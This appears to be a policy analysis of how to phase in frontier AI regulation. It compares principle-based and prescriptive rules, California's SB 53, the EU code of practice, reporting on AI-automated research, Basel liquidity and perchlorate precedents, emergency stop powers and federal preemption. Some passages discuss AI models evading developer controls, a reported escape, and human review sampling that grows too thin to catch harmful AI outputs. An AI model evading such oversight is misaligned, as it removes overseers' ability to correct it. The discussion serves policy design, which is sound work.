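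American nuclear regulators moved in the opposite direction, starting with detailed requirements for reactors and shifting towards broader principles from the 1990s. The detailed requirements had failed to prevent the accident at Three Mile Island, and operators had found them burdensome. Schuett and colleagues point out that nuclear regulators began with more expertise than the industry, which had inherited its technology from the military. AI regulators do not start with more expertise than the companies they regulate.

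The argument depends most on close oversight. Without it, developers governed by a principle would judge their own work. The paper leaves open whether badly aligned incentives favour principles or rules, and companies that can't be trusted to interpret a principle may also game a rule. The recommendation therefore includes building up regulators "urgently" and perhaps stationing some of them in developers' offices, so a legislature that adopted the broad principles but postponed the regulators would not be following the proposal.

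### Regulating the company

A test of one model can miss a danger that comes from how a company works. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable autonomous agent that has no knowledge of dangerous, unpublished biological data, and a much weaker model that has some of that data. Each model might pass its own biological test, but the two together could pose a serious risk.

Ball and Ramakrishnan give other examples of risks that no model test would catch. A foreign government might steal a powerful training method, or an employee might sabotage a safety system. A developer could run dozens or hundreds of small models together, each trained with too little compute to reach a threshold. They would therefore have the law address a company's procedures as a whole, with tests of particular models as one part.

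They prefer the banking model because they think frontier AI is closer to banking than to drug making, since developers keep running, updating and monitoring the systems they sell. A drug maker's later actions don't usually make a drug that has left the factory more dangerous, so the law can approve each drug. The law supervises banks themselves because a failure in a bank's own processes can make a safe product risky overnight.

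Their sample clause sets the threshold at $1 billion in spending, either in the previous calendar year or planned for the current one. They add that a law triggered by a model's dangerous properties would give developers a reason not to look for those properties.

A spending threshold reduces the number of technical conditions needed to decide which companies a law covers. It does less to determine what those companies must do, which Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave open. A law could use a spending threshold and still require covered companies to run an obsolete biological test. Supervising companies' procedures also has a weakness, because a well-run safety department can still rely on a bad test.

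### Leaving the detail to private standards

Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, would rely mainly on voluntary standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, an approach they call "second-best". They argue that no real arrangement can be fully democratic, expert, fast and cheap to enforce, so voluntary standards should be compared with government regulation as it exists. People close to the technology write private standards, rival standards can compete, and companies can use the same standard in many countries.

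Mueller and Yoo accept that nobody has to follow a voluntary standard and that industry may dominate the committees. They think governments can reduce both problems by supporting better-designed processes. But their examples of success come from fields such as the internet and mobile networks, where a company that ignores the standard may be left with a product that won't connect to anything. A developer that skips a biological test faces no such penalty from the market, and other people would suffer most of the harm.

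Mueller and Yoo also disagree with Schuett and colleagues about speed. They expect private bodies to respond quickly to new technology, while Schuett and colleagues observe that a standard can take a long time to update when many participants must reach consensus. Both can be right, because a small industry group can move quickly by leaving out the people whose agreement would give its standard legitimacy.

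A narrower use of private standards looks more promising. Pistillo wants standards bodies to agree on a list of "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills that a model must have before it can do something dangerous. Companies would then adopt the list by reference in their frameworks. In biology, the list might range from explaining a published method to working out why an experiment failed. Developers would test for the same skills but choose their own methods. Pistillo suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, could start the work before official bodies take over. If the list left out an important skill, every company's framework would leave it out too.

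### Two early choices by government

Utah's Digital Signature Act of 1995 made such a choice for electronic signatures by giving legal effect to those made with public-key cryptography. In this method, the signer uses a secret key and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. The act also set up a system of licensed companies, called certification authorities, to vouch that a key belonged to a particular person.

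Few businesses wanted to ask each customer to obtain a certificate, because they could make most online agreements with a typed name, a password or a click. In June 2000 President Clinton signed the federal Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act, which accepted any electronic sound, symbol or process that a person adopted with the intent to sign. It also limited states' ability to favour a particular technology. Utah passed its own technology-neutral law that year and repealed its 1995 act in 2006.

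The cryptography was sound, and people still use it widely. Utah's mistake was to build a legal system around one way of using it before anyone knew whether customers would want that. The act locked in very little, because it allowed other kinds of signature and few companies had invested in licences. It stayed in force for eleven years mainly because it was easy to ignore. But Washington and Minnesota copied the design in similar laws before they had evidence that it worked.

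In October 1950 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved a compulsory standard for colour television, a system from the broadcaster CBS that produced colour with a spinning filter wheel. Existing black-and-white sets could not show its broadcasts without an adapter, and Americans owned roughly ten million sets by the end of that year. The FCC knew that each new set would make the change harder. It had offered to postpone its decision if manufacturers would build sets that could handle both kinds of signal, but too few agreed.

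The FCC was therefore trying to avoid lock-in when it made its choice. The Supreme Court upheld the decision in *RCA v. United States* in May 1951, although Justice Felix Frankfurter doubted that the FCC had needed to choose before a compatible system was ready. CBS began commercial colour broadcasts in June but stopped in October, when the government asked it to suspend production of colour sets to save materials for the Korean War. It had sold very few sets by then. In December 1953 the FCC approved a different system, developed by an industry committee, whose broadcasts existing sets could show in black and white.

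The CBS standard locked almost nobody in, but the older black-and-white standard, adopted by the FCC in 1941, had much more lasting effects. Engineers had to fit the new colour signal into the same channels and keep it readable by the old sets, and full-power American stations used the resulting standard until 2009. Liebowitz and Margolis would point out that this may have been the right decision, because compatibility protected the millions of people who owned the old sets.

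In both cases the cost of switching was low because customers had declined to buy what the government had chosen. AI developers could not decline a compulsory biological test. Every covered company would have to build the test into its release process, and auditors would train on it, so the investment that makes a standard hard to change would begin as soon as the rule took effect. A legislature that wants to endorse one method could, as Utah did, leave other methods lawful.

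### The framework duty in California

California's SB 53 uses the third version of the duty. A large developer must review its framework at least once a year, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general write rules, but the final version instead has the Department of Technology make recommendations to the legislature, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. The legislature will therefore probably have to pass another act to add much detail to the duty.

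*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, describes the reasoning behind SB 53. Legislators face what the study calls an evidence dilemma, a version of the Collingridge dilemma. In response, the law lets companies design their own practices but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices, and government bodies check the companies' claims. The disclosures are supposed to help legislators write better rules later.

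The study leaves open how much detail a framework should contain. More detail would let outsiders compare two developers' biological tests, but a prescribed template could push companies towards the methods its writers had in mind. Ziosi and her colleagues expect California's early choices about such details to shape how the state manages risk for years, so officials could lock in a method through guidance even though the statute names no test. Developers add to this lock-in by writing for several states at once. On the day the Illinois House passed its bill, OpenAI published a single framework to fit the California, New York and Illinois laws, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*.

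Verification is the weaker part of SB 53's trust-but-verify approach. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) accepts that the law holds companies to their own commitments but finds no systematic way to check that they keep them, so the state would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Carnegie study, which is much friendlier to the law, also recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models. Some of the study's contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives incident reports, so they know the subject well but are not all outsiders.

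California has begun to fill the gap with two laws from September 2026 that regulate who may audit AI systems, though Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that they don't require any developer to have an audit. Governor Gavin Newsom's November 18 recommendations go much further. Random Lengths News reports that they would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. If the legislature adopts them, California will have moved from frameworks to firmer rules after about a year, roughly in the order that Schuett and colleagues recommend.

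### Detail below the statute in Europe

The European Union puts more of the detail in writing, in a code of practice rather than the statute. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, but it doesn't name a test. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how a developer can comply.

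The code also relies on company frameworks, but it controls their form. Each developer chooses its own risk tiers, the levels of danger at which it will respond. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above what the model can already do. For the biological duty, a developer could choose between a written test and a laboratory trial, but it would have to state in advance which result would count as dangerous. The code calls for outside evaluators in many cases, but a developer is exempt if it has searched properly and found nobody qualified.

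According to Pistillo, the second draft went further, calling for risk tiers on a scale that would allow comparison between companies "where possible" and for best-effort estimates of when risks might appear. A common scale would make it much easier to see which developer was taking the larger risk, but it would require agreement on how to measure risk, which hardly exists outside cyber.

Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A developer that doesn't sign must show that it complies with the act by other adequate means, so it can lawfully use a better method if it can defend it. European standards bodies may later write formal standards, and a company that follows them will be presumed to comply. This presumption would give developers more certainty, but also more reason to keep using the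 approved method after a better one appears.

A rule that requires "state of the art" testing raises the bar as methods improve, without an amendment. Because the standard changes, a developer may not know exactly what it requires on the day of a release. The largest companies can probably cope with this uncertainty, as Schuett and colleagues assume, and few others currently face it.

### Who decides what is adequate

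Critics of open wording say that it lets developers define safety for themselves. A company could comply with the law by publishing a weak biological test and following it. ARI argues in its blueprint that if companies define safety on their own terms, there are no standards at all. The objection is correct about a law that only requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework, because officials have nothing to compare the framework with.

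ARI's answer is to leave the writing of the framework to the developer and have the government set its minimum content. For each risk domain, the developer would have to explain three things:

- how it evaluates the risk, and why those techniques are sufficient
- the thresholds at which it must respond, in terms of the model's behaviour or test results
- the point at which it notifies federal authorities

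The most important requirement is that developers explain why their techniques are sufficient. A developer that used only a written biology test would have to argue that the test shows whether a novice could succeed in a laboratory. The regulator could reject that argument without prescribing a replacement, and another developer could meet the requirement with a different method.

The regulator would judge whether a framework is good enough, and would never delegate this to private verifiers. It would consult companies, government scientists and independent researchers when setting the standard, but could demand more than current industry practice. If a developer and the regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was good enough, further development or deployment would stop until they resolved the disagreement.

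The FRONTIER Act would give more of that judgement to outsiders by having each very large developer choose a licensed verifier to assess it. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the Commerce Department would set technical qualifications and independence rules for verifiers, who would have access to the developer's operations and records. Verifiers could try different methods, which protects against fixing one too early. But developers would have a reason to choose lenient verifiers, and the government would have to notice when they did.

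ARI's approach avoids that problem but needs officials who can tell a good biological test from a bad one. If they can't, they will either accept whatever developers write or fall back on a checklist of familiar tests, which would become a design standard. ARI would also forbid the regulator from reducing the level of protection, which would make an early mistake about that level harder to correct. ARI's minimum content is still a better starting point than a bare principle or a named test, because it makes developers defend their methods while leaving those methods open to change.

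## Keeping a domain under study without leaving it open indefinitely

Asking developers to defend their test methods works only where they have something to measure, and automated AI research still has no agreed measure. A legislature can instead keep that domain under study and gather evidence through compulsory reports before setting a safety standard. But a badly designed study can run indefinitely or end without the regulator learning anything.

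### What a study period needs

A study period that is meant to end in a decision needs six things:

- *A named body.* One agency runs the study and makes the decision. If several share the job, each can wait for the others.
- *A question that evidence could answer.* An instruction to study automated AI research has no natural end. An agency could find out whether AI-run research shortens the time between major models, and whether people can still check the work.
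- *Compulsory data.* Developers hold nearly all the evidence, and those with the most worrying results have the most reason to keep quiet.
- *An end date.*
- *A trigger for early action*, meaning an event or finding that lets officials step in before the study is over.
- *A default*, which settles what happens if the end date passes and nobody has decided.

Drafters often leave out the default, meaning what happens if the study period ends without a decision, although it determines who gains from delay. If the domain stays unregulated, a company that dislikes the likely rule gains by sending late or confusing data. If a rule takes effect automatically, the company has a reason to help the agency finish, but officials who want the rule can get it by doing nothing. Because the companies hold the data, an automatic rule is probably safer, as long as it is modest and doesn't depend on the missing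 measure. For automated research, it could be the waiting period that Amodei suggested before a developer uses a new model to build the next one.

### ARI's reporting scheme for automated research

ARI's detailed plan for collecting the data copies the Securities and Exchange Commission's system for listed companies, which file a report every quarter and another within days of certain important events.

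Each covered developer would report quarterly on how much of its research and development is done by AI systems. The statute would name four broad categories of activity, one of them covering safety, evaluation and oversight. The regulator would set the subcategories and the rules for measuring them. ARI expects the categories to still apply if developers change how they build models, because the categories describe general functions.

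Each report would rely mainly on figures that an examiner can audit, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work in each category. Developers could supplement these with their own estimates, for instance of the researcher hours that AI replaced. Auditable figures are an improvement on Anthropic's figure of 26%, which rests on ratings by the company's own models. But a share of computing power can mislead just as a share of projects can, because an AI system might use very little computing power to choose the next experiment and a great deal to run one that a person designed. A company could also have an employee approve each batch of experiments with a click and call the work human-led, unless the measurement rules prevented it.

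The report would also describe human oversight, using a test that the regulator fixes in advance. The test would cover whether people can and do step in before AI output enters other research, whether the output comes slowly enough for a supervisor to assess each action, whether the supervisor has the information to check that the system is safe, and whether the review procedure leaves people in material control. Developers would support their answers with sampling rates, such as the share of autonomous outputs that a person examined.

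Sampling rates are useful because they show oversight weakening as automation grows. Suppose ten of a developer's AI outputs contain a harmful change, and reviewers pick outputs at random. If they check 20% of all outputs, they have an 89% chance of picking at least one of the ten. If the volume of work grows tenfold and the number of reviewers stays the same, they check 2%, and the chance drops to 18%. A reviewer who picks one of the ten still has to recognise the change as harmful.

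Between quarterly reports, a developer would have four business days after discovering a material change in automation to report it, along with any response its own safety framework required. "Material" would be hard to define, because AI research has no equivalent of the decades of court decisions that securities lawyers can consult on what matters to an investor. Khan points out that Congress passed a law on reporting critical cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. A crude numerical threshold would be better than having no settled definition. The regulator could start with any rise of five percentage points in the autonomous share of computing power, and change the figure by rule after a year of reports.

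The filings would be confidential, apart from public summaries in the safety category and an annual report that combines the companies' figures. ARI would penalise companies for knowingly false statements and missing records, but protect honest corrections and never penalise a company merely for a truthful disclosure. Companies would still have some reason to understate their automation, because a filing could lead to an examination, heavier reporting duties or a stricter standard later.

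ARI would study automated research but also apply its federal minimum standards to it, as it would to the other four domains. ARI argues that the domain needs special treatment because human oversight shrinks as automation grows, which leaves less time to set up disclosure. That is a good reason to start the reports immediately, but it doesn't show that a regulator could judge what threshold is adequate before the first reports arrive. Once a standard was set, ARI's rules would allow the level of protection only to rise. If the regulator waited a year before setting the first standard for this domain, it would have four reports from each developer.

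The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require much less. A large developer would send a summary of its own assessment of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another schedule agreed with the Under Secretary. The bill does not require comparable figures, so an official could read several years of summaries without learning which company had automated the most.

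### Developing the measures first

Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would work with developers, academics, security agencies and foreign partners to develop ways to measure recursive self-improvement before much reporting begins. Developers would share "appropriate" measurements, and certified outside assessors would periodically check them using CAISI's methods. CAISI would then help policymakers judge whether more safeguards were needed. In September OpenAI repeated its call for shared measures, alongside a call for mandatory national regulation.

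The plan assigns the work to CAISI and treats it as urgent, but it sets no deadline for the indicators and requires no decision based on them, so CAISI could still be refining them in 2030 without violating the plan.

Khan worries most about the companies' influence. They would help design the measures and supply the data, and whoever defines the benchmark for self-improvement also decides what counts as dangerous. She accepts that CAISI can't do without the companies, because they have most of the expertise. She proposes publishing the methods, having independent researchers validate them, and leaving the final text to the public body. She also doubts that CAISI could build this many new functions at once. Running evaluations, writing standards, certifying assessors and inventing a measure of self-improvement would all require the same few experts, who can earn more in industry.

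If every company builds systems to report its autonomous share of computing power, that figure could become the accepted measure simply because everybody has it. Settling on a measure before requiring reports would reduce that risk. But a reporting form is far easier to change than a safeguard, and ARI would make developers keep their internal records. Once CAISI had a better measure, it could use those records to recalculate the earlier quarters. If companies keep no records until the measure is ready, figures for the early years can't be calculated later.

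### Bank liquidity rules, and a fixed date for a draft standard

Banking offers the main precedent for binding firms after a period of observation. In the financial crisis of 2007–2008, some banks that looked solvent ran out of cash, because lenders and depositors left faster than the banks could sell assets. In December 2010 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators, responded with a liquidity coverage ratio. It was part of the package of reforms known as Basel III:

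liquid assets ÷ expected net cash outflow over 30 days of stress

The ratio had to be at least 100%. To calculate the outflow, the committee had to assume how much of each kind of funding would leave in a crisis, and it had little data on that. It therefore published the full draft, opened an observation period in 2011, and set January 1, 2015, as the date the minimum would apply. Regulators collected figures from more than 200 banks. In mid-2011 the larger ones averaged about 90%, and the banks below the minimum were short of liquid assets by a total of about €1.76 trillion.

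The committee published a revised ratio in January 2013. It lowered the share of ordinary uninsured deposits that companies were assumed to withdraw in a month of stress from 75% to 40%. For emergency credit lines that banks had promised to companies, the assumed use fell from 100% to 30%. Banks could also count some shares, lower-rated corporate bonds and mortgage securities as liquid, at a discount and within a limit. A few changes tightened the rule, including its treatment of some derivatives.

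A bank with €50 billion of such deposits, €20 billion of such credit lines and no cash coming in would have needed €57.5 billion in liquid assets under the draft, €37.5 billion for the deposits and €20 billion for the credit lines. Under the revised rule it would have needed €26 billion, €20 billion for the deposits and €6 billion for the credit lines. The committee also phased the requirement in instead of applying it in full on a single date. The minimum was 60% in January 2015 and rose by 10 points a year to 100% in January 2019, so this bank would have needed only €15.6 billion in the first year. Some governments moved faster, with the United States requiring its largest banks to reach 100% by January 2017 and the EU setting a deadline of January 2018.

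Regulators changed nearly everything about the rule during the observation period except the date it began to bind. The fixed date is the part worth copying, because it meant banks had nothing to gain by prolonging arguments over the content. It is less clear how much the data contributed to the changes, because banks had been telling regulators that the draft would reduce lending, the euro crisis was under way, and most of the revisions made compliance easier.

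Regulators also learned more from the observation period about the cost of compliance than about the danger of a run. Silicon Valley Bank, which American regulators had exempted from the ratio, held mostly uninsured deposits from companies. In March 2023 its customers withdrew about $42 billion in a day, roughly a quarter of its deposits, and the bank expected requests for another $100 billion the next day. The revised rule assumed that 40% of such deposits would leave in a month. Ordinary reports from 2011 could show what each bank would have to buy to comply, but not how fast depositors would withdraw their money twelve years later. A year of uneventful reports from AI developers would have the same limitation.

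Observation would be harder for AI than it was for banking. The Basel Committee began with a complete formula and a number. A regulator could draft something similar for cyber operations, and perhaps for known biological agents, but not for automated research or loss of control. The Basel sample had more than 200 banks, so one unusual bank hardly mattered, but a single developer's habits could dominate the figures for frontier AI. The timetable would also have to be much shorter. Eight years passed between the Basel draft and the full minimum, which is four times the life of a benchmark that stays useful for two years.

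### Perchlorate, and deadlines that nobody enforced

Perchlorate, a chemical in rocket fuel and fireworks, interferes with the thyroid gland, which is a particular concern for fetal brain development. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put it on its first list of candidates for drinking-water regulation in 1998. The agency then required water systems to test for it, and about 4% of them found it between 2001 and 2005. The EPA proposed in 2008 not to regulate perchlorate, but decided in February 2011 to regulate it.

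The Safe Drinking Water Act gave the agency 24 months from that decision to propose a limit and another 18 months to finish it, so the rule was due in August 2014. The EPA missed both deadlines. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued in 2016 and won a court-approved timetable. The agency published a proposal in 2019, but in 2020 it withdrew its original decision to regulate, arguing that perchlorate had become less common and that newer analysis pointed to a higher safe level. In May 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that the Act did not allow the agency to withdraw the decision.

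In January 2026 the EPA again proposed a limit on perchlorate, asking for comments on 20, 40 and 80 micrograms per litre. A court-approved agreement requires the final rule by May 2027, 29 years after perchlorate was added to the list and almost 13 years after the original deadline.

The study had no default outcome for a missed deadline, though it had most of what a good study needs: a responsible agency, a legal test, compulsory data and, after 2011, firm dates. When a deadline passed, water systems had no new obligations, and the agency faced no consequences until somebody sued. The earlier stage was even looser, because the Act requires the EPA to decide on at least five listed contaminants every five years but lets it choose which ones. A chemical can therefore stay on the list while the agency meets its quota with easier cases.

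The EPA's reasons in 2020 were plausible, and an agency should be able to change its mind when the evidence changes. The court's reading makes a decision to regulate binding, but it could also make officials slower to take one. An AI law could let an agency close a study without issuing a rule if it published the evidence before the end date. After that date, the default would apply.

Massachusetts and California did protect their residents in the meantime, setting limits of 2 micrograms per litre in 2006 and 6 in 2007 respectively, because the Act lets states go further than the EPA. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, so a stalled federal study could leave a gap that no state could fill. Representative Trahan's November revision would remove much of that danger by letting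 states keep laws that are more protective, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### Stopping a model before a standard exists

A regulator may find a model that already looks dangerous while it is still studying a domain. Three proposals would let the government act without waiting for a standard, and they differ most in when a judge gets involved.

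| Proposal | Who stops the model | What the government must show | When a court can consider it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARI | Named senior officials | Present or imminent severe harm | The government must go to court within 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | After a final order, which can take 45 days |
| Anthropic's reported draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Foreseeable and imminent risk above fixed casualty or damage figures | Before anything stops |

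ARI's order could halt development, internal use or release, require particular safeguards, or recall a model already in service. It would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did, the order would stay in force during a quick court review, but would lapse if the court didn't rule within a fixed period. The government would need substantial evidence to win.

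This power is quick to use and has an early check, but much depends on what "severe harm" means. Khan criticises OpenAI's blueprint for making several duties depend on "severe risk" without defining it, and ARI's phrase has the same problem until someone writes the criteria ARI wants in the statute. Evidence would also be hard to find in the domains that most need the power. An official who suspected that a model was escaping control would have three days to take the case to court, with no accepted test to cite.

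The FRONTIER Act lays out a longer procedure. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too imminent to wait. The developer would then have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. The provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would require a full written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it repeatedly by making a new finding each time. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a person who deliberately broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

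The Secretary would have to apply published test methods where they exist, but could issue such an order on other evidence where they don't. Developers have more reason to object to the delay in judicial review. Except on constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, so a company might lose six weeks of a model's commercial life to an order that nobody outside the Commerce Department had examined.

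People who worry more about the models could object that the power might rarely be used in time. Outside verifiers would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk, but only the very large developers would have to hire them. The Secretary could also do nothing after an alert, and the bill would bar every other federal official, including the President, from restricting a model on the same ground.

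Because renewals are unlimited, a Secretary could keep a restriction in place for years, 90 days at a time, without ever writing a standard that applied to all developers. Congress could prevent this by requiring the department to propose an ordinary rule for that danger within, say, 180 days of the first renewal.

Anthropic's draft bill is private, and what is known of it comes from Politico's October reporting. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., and no other part of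 the government could suspend the model.

In June the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Requiring the government to convince a judge first would protect companies from arbitrary orders of that kind. Courts can issue emergency orders within hours when the evidence is ready, but the model would keep running until the judge was convinced. Khan described Anthropic's published framework as one in which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests. The bill would give the government a much narrower power, because it would have to show imminent mass harm in court, although Anthropic told Reuters that the bill represents the framework's proposals.

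Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The Commerce Department's powers have apparently also been a sticking point in the Senate. Anthropic objected to a provision in a bipartisan draft that would give the department a continuing power to seek injunctions, according to a Punchbowl report relayed in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to proposing a bill*. This account is second-hand and comes from unnamed sources, so it deserves some caution.

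Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) observes that no incident disclosed so far has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The power might still have been available, because the test concerns threatened harm rather than past harm. But officials would have to use small incidents to argue that a very large one was likely. Even after the July breach at Hugging Face, a judge would want to know why the next escape was likely to injure 50 people soon.

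These powers suit sudden dangers. American water law includes a similar power for imminent and substantial threats to health, and it works better for a contaminated well than for low levels of a chemical in many water systems. Automated AI research resembles the second case, and neither Anthropic's reported draft nor the FRONTIER Act counts it as a route to catastrophe. The study period for automated research therefore needs its own trigger, based on the reports. For example, if a developer's review-sampling rate fell below a set level, the agency could have 60 days to decide whether to impose an interim limit.

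### When informal review becomes permanent

While Congress considers these powers, the executive branch has been using less formal ones. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, reports that the White House has decided to keep secret its framework for the voluntary reviews under the June executive order. She lists what happened in the first two months: an export-control order that shut down Anthropic's models for 19 days, a restricted two-week rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and a list of roughly 100 organisations with approved access, chosen on unpublished criteria. The administration also reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. ARI claims that the administration regularly prevents releases based on unspecified criteria.

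De Mooy accepts that a security review before release is reasonable in principle, but she fears that a process built on White House discretion will become the permanent way of governing frontier AI, with no contribution from researchers or the public. Lock-in could come from developers, who learn what particular officials want and build their release schedules around it. It could also come from the approved organisations, which get powerful models before their competitors do and so have every reason to defend the list. Another President could revoke the order, but the routine it established could outlast it, as the 10²⁶ threshold outlasted the order it came from.

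Secrecy also makes lock-in hard to detect. Nobody outside the process can show that a better rule exists without knowing what the reviewers test, how long they take or what they have found.

Most of De Mooy's remedies would make the review more like a proper study. The government would publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review but keep its test methods classified. Export controls have long worked this way, with public limits on features such as the length of encryption keys. Each review would end in one of a few defined outcomes, with written reasons, and the developer could appeal. The public would get yearly figures on how many models the government had reviewed, for how long and with what result. If officials repeatedly failed to report, the question would go back to Congress.

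By default, she would let the developer go ahead with release when the time runs out, unless the government cited a specific legal power to keep the restriction. Khan objects to almost the same default in OpenAI's blueprint because the review would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. She would prefer a time-limited extension. The two positions could be combined by giving an overworked reviewer one short extension, with written reasons, after which the model would be released unless the government obtained an emergency order. Congress would have to create that emergency power first, because an executive order can't.

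## Setting the order and dates of the phases

Some parts of a phased law can't work until others are in place. An official can't use an emergency power until Congress has created it, nobody can audit a model's biological capabilities without a method for testing them, and a developer can't comply with an audit requirement until it can hire an auditor. A legislature that sets dates without working out these dependencies may not notice them until a date arrives.

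### What has to come first

Khan argues that the obligations in OpenAI's blueprint form a sequence with unstated prerequisites. For example, the blueprint would require annual audits, but there are very few qualified auditors, so it also calls for CAISI to certify assessors and help build the profession. Khan expects this work to take years and would put it near the start of any realistic timetable.

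Other duties can start almost at once. Khan considers transparency the most ready part of the blueprint, because developers already publish safety frameworks and Congress could copy the disclosure rules in California and the EU. Financial law also has well-tested whistleblower protections that could serve as models. Connecticut has passed a narrow law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers, according to Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie.

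How soon audits can start depends on what they check. A compliance audit compares a developer's conduct with its own framework, so it needs only a framework and a competent auditor. An adequacy audit judges whether the framework is good enough. That requires a standard, and a standard for a dangerous capability usually requires a test. The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 check compliance, so they can begin before anyone has settled what makes a good test for dangerous biological capabilities.

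*Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) proposes an order that respects most of these dependencies. A regulator would first write reporting templates and common risk categories. Developers would then test their models against common thresholds and report the results, while the regulator accredited auditors and corrected its standards. Compulsory audits, licences and penalties would come last.

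This plan is weakest in its middle phase. Developers would have to report but would not yet face penalties for failing to, so the regulator would refine its standards using data only from companies that chose to cooperate. Penalties for not filing could apply from the first report, because they don't depend on a test method or an auditor. Ayobami also sets no dates and names no event that would end a phase.

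### An invented timetable

Suppose a law requires audits of adequacy, and that developing test methods takes 12 months, rulemaking 12, accrediting assessors 9, and the transition period for companies to prepare 6. These durations are invented to show how the order of the work affects the start date.

| Step | Length | One step at a time | Accreditation alongside rulemaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop test methods | 12 months | Months 0–12 | Months 0–12 |
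| Write the rules | 12 months | Months 12–24 | Months 12–24 |
| Accredit assessors | 9 months | Months 24–33 | Months 12–21 |
| Transition | 6 months | Months 33–39 | Months 24–30 |

The audits start 39 months after the law passes if the agency takes one step at a time, and 30 months after if it accredits assessors while it writes the rules. If Congress passed the law in June 2027, they would start in September 2030 or December 2029.

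The critical path is the longest chain of dependent steps in a project, so a delay anywhere on it delays the whole project. In the faster plan, it runs through test methods, rulemaking and transition. Accreditation could run three months late without moving the start date, so speeding it up would gain nothing. Finishing the test methods six months sooner would bring the start date forward by six months, so extra money and staff should go to them first.

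The faster plan also has risks. The agency would be accrediting assessors against a draft rule, and if the rule changed, some would have to qualify again. And the transition can't start until both parallel steps are finished. If each step independently had an 80% chance of finishing within 12 months, there would be only a 64% chance that both finished on time.

Some risk domains would also take longer than others. If an agency needed only 3 months to settle on cyber tests, because good ones already exist, cyber audits could begin after 21 months. If it needed 36 months for automated AI research, those audits would begin after 54 months. A law with one start date for both would either delay the cyber audits by 33 months or require the AI research audits 33 months too early. A separate timetable for each domain would be better.

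### When to displace state law

Preemption needs no test methods or assessors, so Congress can preempt state laws on the day it passes the federal law. Khan sees this as the main danger in OpenAI's blueprint. If state laws lapse on enactment and the federal system can't work until later, neither will cover developers in the meantime. On the invented timetable, that gap lasts 30 to 39 months.

Her criticism is right about that sequence, but OpenAI may have a different one in mind. The blueprint, which Khan reprints, would preempt state laws "with this comprehensive federal framework in place". A bill would have to specify whether "in place" means working, which would leave no gap, or only enacted, which would leave the full gap.

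The gap would also affect some duties more than others. Khan accepts that Congress could copy California's definitions and penalties wholesale where federal and state requirements overlap. If the copied duties took effect on enactment, companies would keep publishing frameworks and reporting incidents much as they do now. The gap would disrupt the Illinois audits more. If Congress preempted them in June 2027 and federal audits began in December 2029, developers would face no compulsory audit for the 23 months from January 2028. States would also lose the power to respond to new dangers for the full 30 months, no matter how much of their existing law Congress had copied.

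American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* sets out the case for a single federal baseline: developers build frontier models on a national scale, their work raises national security questions, and conflicting state rules would raise costs. The House discussion draft it describes would preempt state rules on training, evaluation and release for three years, but leave states free to enforce consumer protection and other general laws.

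There are also reasons to preempt early. If states keep legislating while an agency spends 30 months preparing, companies will build compliance systems for rules that Congress intends to replace, and will then have a reason to resist the change. New York's regulator can write further rules, and California's governor has recommended a much more demanding regime, so the state laws may become less similar. Companies may also refuse to support a bill that only promises preemption later, since another Congress could break the promise.

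The similarity of the New York, California and Illinois laws weakens these arguments, because immediate preemption would remove few conflicts today. Khan also warns that preemption is among the hardest parts of a statute to revisit.

The three-year limit in the House draft guards against permanent preemption. But if the three years ran from enactment, the states would regain power three months before federal audits began under the slower timetable. Under the faster one, Congress would have only six months of experience with the audits before it had to decide whether to renew preemption.

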